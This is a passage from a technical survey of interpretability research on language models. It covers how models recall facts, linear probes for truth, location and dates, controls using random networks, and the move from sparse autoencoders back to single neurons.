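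Two studies from 2026 found closer agreement between tracing and editing in other kinds of model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* found that in models that take audio as well as text, layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Tracing and edit success followed almost the same pattern across layers in one, LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but not in the other, Dream (0.33). Both studies compared layers or positions, which is closer to Meng and colleagues' original averages than to the fact-by-fact test, so they don't show that tracing one fact reveals the best place to edit it.

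### Three steps from subject to answer

The mismatch between tracing and editing led another group to study how a model retrieves a fact, as opposed to where it keeps it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly with "Apple". They described three steps:

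1. **Enrichment.** Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the stream at its last token.
2. **Passage of the relation.** Attention carries information from the other words, such as "is owned by", to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** Attention in higher layers takes the required attribute from the subject's position and adds it to the last position.

Attention doesn't reach later words, so the model's computation at "Music" can't depend on the rest of the prompt. It therefore makes sense for the model to gather many facts there. To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The average share of tokens that appeared in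 the passages rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. The logit lens is unreliable in lower layers, which could exaggerate the rise, but this unreliability can't easily explain the difference between the two effects, since the researchers measured both at the same later layer.

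Attention knockout tests when information moves between two positions by setting the attention scores between them to $-\infty$, so that the softmax gives them zero weight. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject over nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The effect was largest in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

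For the last step, they looked for layers where the attention update at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. They found at least one such layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. At the subject's position, the same answer had an average rank of about 1,000, so the heads were selecting it from many candidates. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, a head's weights linked the subject to the answer. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in attention weights, whereas Meng and colleagues had described attention as mainly copying information.

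The roles of MLPs and attention in factual recall also vary by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but found that recall in Qwen-based models is more concentrated in attention.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at enrichment in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for the fewest steps that still produce "German". They passed the vector for "Angela Merkel" directly from one layer to another and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer stayed "German", the model didn't need the skipped layers. In their worked example, the search goes from the embedding straight to layer 4, then to layer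 8.

Most facts required several layers, which were often not adjacent. Most also had at least one backup route through other layers, usually longer and deeper, much like the backup heads in the name-completion circuit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the editing results, because an edit can succeed by changing any step that retrieval needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. Their explanation fits the evidence, though their experiments patched activations and did not edit weights. Studies of single neurons have also found facts spread over many parts of a model.

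### Two-hop questions

A prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the model to retrieve first the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If facts about people are in early and middle layers, a model that identifies Lennon too late may have no suitable layers left for retrieving her name.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 such questions and tested six LLaMA and Pythia models. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since the model could be using a shortcut. They then compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong even though it answered each half correctly on its own.

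To identify the entity in an activation, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts the activation into a different prompt and has the model describe it. The prompt lists names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends in a placeholder, which the activation replaces.

On questions answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at "Imagine" at an average of 14% to 34% of the model's depth, and the final answer first became readable at the last position at 38% to 51%. Attention knockout and other tests indicated that information passed between the two positions mostly in the middle layers. On failed questions, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two, so lateness alone is a weak explanation of the failures.

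Biran and colleagues used back-patching as a more direct test. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the activation at an earlier layer, so that it passed through some layers twice. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had first answered incorrectly, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

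These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and some may succeed by luck. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) added a control that inserted an activation from a prompt with a different answer. In its first run, the best pair of layers gave 36.7% correct answers, against 29.0% for the control. In a second run with more questions, that pair's lead fell to under 3 points, and another pair did better, with 40.0% against 31.2%. The paper concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where the second hop takes place.

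Whether models resolve the hops in order is also in dispute. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the bridge entity was prominent by layer 5 of the model studied and that the final answer gained probability after that, which supports the sequential account. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Patchscopes to three-hop questions that GPT-J answered correctly and found the opposite order. At the last position, the final answer became readable at layer 5 on average, before the two bridge entities (layers 10 and 11). A model that worked strictly hop by hop should show the bridge entities first. Being readable early doesn't prove that the model has finished computing the answer, so this result weakens the sequential account without establishing an alternative. Researchers have since repeated two-hop tests with the Jacobian lens.

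If late layers lack the necessary facts, one remedy is to give earlier layers access to later results. *Back Attention* (2025) does this by letting a lower layer attend to activations that higher layers computed in a previous pass. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned faster than an ordinary one-layer model.

A simpler remedy is to have the model write out the intermediate step. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the second retrieval can start from the first layer. Without that step, even simple two-hop questions can be hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained a range of models and asked them for a birth year that they could find only by first identifying the person. Most stayed near random guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to do better, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt included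 500 tokens of background text.

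## 2022–2025: probing the middle layers for truth, place and time

Research on factual recall studied how models retrieve individual facts. From 2022, other researchers trained probes to look for more general properties in language models' activations, such as whether a statement is true, where a place is or when a person died. They mostly sought a single direction for each property, and found the clearest directions in the middle layers.

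### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) connect it to an older finding that the word vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female difference. They counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them published that year.

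The strong version says that models represent every feature as a direction. This is false, since GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version says that models represent some features this way, which no single counterexample can refute. Lee and colleagues therefore propose to test one model, layer, feature and dataset $D$ at a time. A property $y$ is linearly represented at layer $\ell$ if some $w$ and $b$ keep the average error within a chosen tolerance:

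$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{loss}\big(w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Whether the model uses the property is a separate claim, and it takes an intervention to test it.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers define the feature. In a transformer trained on games of Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer.

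### Two ways to find a direction

Logistic regression is the usual linear probe for two classes, $p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The other common method skips the training and takes the difference between the class means, as steering often does:

$$d = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The two can disagree. Suppose that a false statement has the two-dimensional activation (−1, 0) and a true one has (1, 0), and that the activation then shifts by (2, 2) if the statement is about a capital city and by (−2, −2) if it is about any other city.

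| Statement | Activation | Score with $w = (1, -1)$ | Score with $d = (2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, capital | (3, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| True, other city | (−1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
| False, capital | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| False, other city | (−3, −2) | −1 | −6 |

Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of capitals and classifies all four statements correctly. The difference in means misclassifies two of them but is the better direction for an intervention. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the false statement about a capital gives (3, 2), exactly the activation of the true one. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which is classified as true but has half the original value of the capital feature.

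Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend the difference in means for this reason. To classify new examples of the same kind, they multiply it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. With unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, the result points in the same direction as logistic regression.

### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to answer questions from a model's activations even when its output is false and people can't supply reliable labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word, and then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

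$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that gives both answers 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both orientations and kept the better one.

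"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. On GPT-J, the only one of the six built like GPT-2, CCS scored 61.7% and the model's own answers scored 56.0%.

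These scores come from the last layer, but middle layers did better in T5 and UnifiedQA, which have an encoder followed by a decoder. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed about as accurate on the encoder's activations but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's, which are closer to the output. A prefix of correct answers had similar effects on the models, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the falsehoods in it.

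None of the main experiments changed an activation along the CCS direction, so they show that the direction helps to answer questions but don't show that the models use it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-no property of the question, let $g$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p(x^+) = g$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g$ makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so they also ran experiments.

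In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie-review prompts and trained probes at layer 30 of the 80-layer Chinchilla. CCS did no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive, but many of its runs identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

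These experiments show that someone without labels couldn't tell whether CCS had found the wrong feature. They don't show that it does so in ordinary questions, because the distractions were deliberately prominent. CCS's loss function may not matter much. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction along which the paired activations differed most, and this scored 70.1%, almost as high as CCS.

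### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict numbers instead of classes. They ran names of places, people and works through Llama-2 and Pythia models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. From the matrix of activations $A$ and the true coordinates or dates $Y$, they fitted a ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

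$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The table gives results for Llama-2-70B. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for on names it hasn't seen, measured at 60% of the model's depth. The error for a name is the share of other names whose predictions land closer to its correct point than its own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the researchers removed a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year from the probe's training data and tested the probe on it.

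| Dataset | $R^2$, linear probe | $R^2$, MLP probe | Error, normal training | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
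| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

MLP probes did little better than linear ones, which supports the linear hypothesis for these properties. Scores rose smoothly through the first half of each model and then levelled off.

A probe could score well even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn from its training labels where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data. The error more than doubled but stayed far below chance, and the probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself. The probes for dates lost much less accuracy.

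The researchers intervened on single neurons, not on the probe's direction. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe and forced one, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, to a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. The result is good evidence that the model uses that neuron for dates, but only indirect evidence about the direction and little evidence about the map.

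### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark tested the direction itself. They first used activation patching to find which activations in LLaMA-2-13B to study. The prompt gave two labelled examples, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied its activations into the Chicago run one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

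Three groups of activations mattered: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The second group seemed most likely to represent the statement's truth. The researchers trained their probes at the full stop in layer 15 of 40, the highest layer in that group.

In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites could tell true statements about Spanish vocabulary from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. To check that the probes weren't just detecting likely text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish text with a likely last word from text with an unlikely one. These did worse than chance on some negated statements, where the true version is often less likely than the false one. For example, after "The city of Paris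 is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

For the intervention, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and checked how the model labelled the statement. If $\Delta$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{false, edited}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}}{\Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}}$$

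An effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The test statements were about Spanish vocabulary, which none of the probes had trained on.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
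| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

This is the strongest causal evidence of the three studies. It also shows that a direction found by CCS can affect a model's answers, at least when the training statements are simple. The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have shown the differences in effect.

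In the last row, however, a direction for likely text changed many answers even though its probe is poor at recognising truth. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this, but they suggest it may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. An intervention on negated statements would separate the two better.

### Negation and the choice of layer

In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and lined up in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the lower layers may represent something like close association, which would link "Paris" with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not".

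*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. But probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all negated facts, and only those from the middle layers generalised to them. A high score on the training task is therefore a poor guide to which layer represents truth.

The best layers for truth probes are often somewhat before the middle. In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used layers at roughly 33% to 41% of the depth. It also proposed that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe.

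Others doubt that there is a single truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common probes gave no reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. The models also encoded truth and falsehood asymmetrically and had a separate signal for statements that were neither, which a single line from false to true can't represent.

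### Middle layers against the last layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks, using each layer's activations as text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The comparison favours intermediate layers because the best of many is picked after seeing the scores, but chance alone wouldn't put the best layer near the middle so often.

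Their explanation relies on a measure of how widely a text's token vectors spread. If $Z$ is the matrix with one token vector per row and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy of a set of vectors is zero if they all lie along one line and $\log k$ if they spread equally over $k$ directions. In Pythia, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues take this to mean that these layers discard noise while keeping the information that other tasks need, whereas the last layer becomes too specialised in predicting the next token.

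The explanation fits some architectures better than others. Entropy stays high throughout BERT and changes little with depth in Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent-style state instead of attention. Yet intermediate layers beat the final one in both models, so a strong dip in entropy can't be necessary for the advantage. In four image transformers, accuracy kept rising towards the final layers. A fifth, AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch in sequence, had both the dip and a peak in accuracy at intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that sequential prediction causes the compression, which is plausible but rests on only one image model of this kind.

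These results also lack a full theoretical explanation. The main mathematical arguments for linear representations apply to the final layer, because the unembedding acts on it directly. But as Lee and colleagues point out, researchers have repeatedly found the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. "Layer by Layer" offers a reason why those layers make better embeddings, but not why they should represent properties linearly.

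### Probes on random networks

Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible findings on untrained networks with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

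Alain and Bengio had already seen probes do well on untrained layers, so beating random guessing doesn't show that training put a property there. Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and computing

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

They tried this with 100 copies. For sentiment in BERT, probes at every layer easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers were significantly better than probes on random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

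They also repeated the test on world places with Pythia-160M, the smallest model Gurnee and Tegmark had used. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and clearly better by the final layers. So training added spatial information beyond the embeddings, but a good part of the map came from the names.

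Each control addresses a different version of the objection. Randomising the whole network tests whether the probe's accuracy depends on training at all. Randomising only the layers, while keeping the trained embeddings, tests what the layers add to the embeddings. Shuffled labels, like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, show how much a probe can learn without a real pattern. Twenty random copies are enough to reach a $\hat{p}$ below 0.05.

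The objection is weaker against Marks and Tegmark's results. Knowing which words appear in comparisons of numbers doesn't help in judging Spanish vocabulary, so a probe that relied on words alone shouldn't transfer from one to the other. The objection matters more for the space probes. Llama-2-70B's $R^2$ of 0.91 is about twice what Pythia-160M's embeddings gave, but a larger model's embeddings may also contain more information about places. Only the same comparison on Llama-2 would show how much location information its layers add.

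## 2022–2026: sparse autoencoders and the return to single neurons

Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, such as one for truth or location. A language model may represent millions of other properties, and its MLP neurons are the natural place to search for them. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. From 2022, superposition was the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and many researchers stopped studying single neurons and trained sparse autoencoders to find features instead. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and argued that they are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed.

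### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles, but it can hold vastly more if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. Their simplest network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller vector $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

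$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and every entry of $b$ is −0.31. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, its dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 1 is left, at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, their sum points along feature 2, and the network outputs only feature 2. When each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8% of inputs, so the network gains more from the extra features than it loses in errors.

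Neither coordinate of $h$ has a single meaning in this network. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first coordinate is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for the other two. If a language model's MLPs work the same way, each neuron represents an arbitrary mixture of features, since the network could have packed them in many equally good ways. In a July 2024 update from Anthropic, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem.

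A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. For example, if a network with two neurons represents one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the network has no more features than dimensions.

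### How a sparse autoencoder works

If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to learn the set from enough activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this with an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature values $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

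Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder learns to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activation. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. In the basic version, the decoder's columns have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the columns to compensate.

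The penalty does not guarantee that the autoencoder finds the features that the model uses. In the pentagon, an autoencoder with the right five directions could represent the sum of features 1 and 3 as one unit of each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or as 0.62 units of feature 2, for a penalty of $0.62\lambda$. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so training leads to the second, even though the active features were 1 and 3. Exact collisions like this are rare in a space with thousands of dimensions, but training still pushes the autoencoder towards descriptions with a lower penalty.

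### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text. Another feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. A rater scored features and neurons from 0 to 14 for how clear and consistent they seemed, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

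Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute. It also holds the combined output of all earlier layers, which should help them find features that the model spreads over several layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain the most abstract features, since the early layers are close to the input tokens and the late layers to the output tokens.

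They built dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active on a large sample of text.

One of the features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and also in photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. To test what a feature does, Templeton and colleagues held its value at a chosen number $c$ while the model ran. If $d_i$ is the feature's decoder column, this changes the activation to

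$$\tilde{h} = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict normal output for code with a bug.

The bridge experiment shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour, but not how the model ordinarily uses it, because a value ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use. Removing features is more informative about ordinary use. Claude 3 Sonnet can name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

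The dictionaries were far from complete. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The features also had little in common with individual neurons. For 82% of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3. This does not show that the neurons were uninterpretable.

Few researchers outside the large companies could afford to train such dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) therefore provided more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In December 2025, Gemma Scope 2 covered every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers could then study how features change with depth without training their own autoencoders.

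### Poor results on practical tasks

One sign of trouble was how much less well a model predicted text when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activation. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream made a model about as good at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

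Papers often reported the same damage in a way that made it look small. *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, reported that its features recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides. But deleting a whole component is so harmful that even a poor copy recovers much of that reduction. Bushnaq also noted that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements are harder to achieve as the loss gets lower. Leo Gao, who had trained autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed with the criticism but wanted researchers to also judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features.

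In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones phrased differently from those in the training data. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect on both familiar and new phrasings. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one that combined about 20 features did well on familiar phrasings but distinctly worse on new ones. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

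Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It generalised worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. This result is stronger evidence against autoencoders than the first comparison, which favoured probes because the researchers already had labels for what they were looking for.

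Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They selected the autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier, or probe, on those. Autoencoders seemed most likely to help when data were poor, so the researchers also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. In each setting, they took a set of standard classifiers and picked the one with the best validation score for each dataset. Adding autoencoder probes to the set brought no consistent improvement, although the probes did better on some datasets. The researchers could use the features to find mislabelled examples and misleading correlations, but they could also find these with simpler methods.

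A third result cast doubt on the scores that had made features look interpretable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then tried to predict where it would be active in other text. The scores were similar for trained and random models. Features from the random models were mostly simple, often tied to a single token, so a feature can score high just by responding to a particular word in the input.

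Companies kept using the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe autoencoders as a valuable tool for investigating worrying behaviour in its models, but report that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature values, many of them about syntax or specific words. Researchers in its Fellows programme tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. When a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge model chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features.

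### The case that neurons were legible all along

Researchers accepted the extra compute and errors of sparse autoencoders on the assumption that individual neurons were unusable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showing that circuits built from MLP neurons need no more components than circuits built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

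Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* described a network that seemed to spread its car feature over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination. He also thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

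Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that image network, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture but the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into specific types. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

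He explains the remaining odd neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows in small steps. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final state could mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture.

Most recent language models use SwiGLU neurons, which have a more complicated structure than those in GPT-2. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers and adds the result, times a fixed vector $w$, to the stream:

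$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \Delta h = a\,w$$

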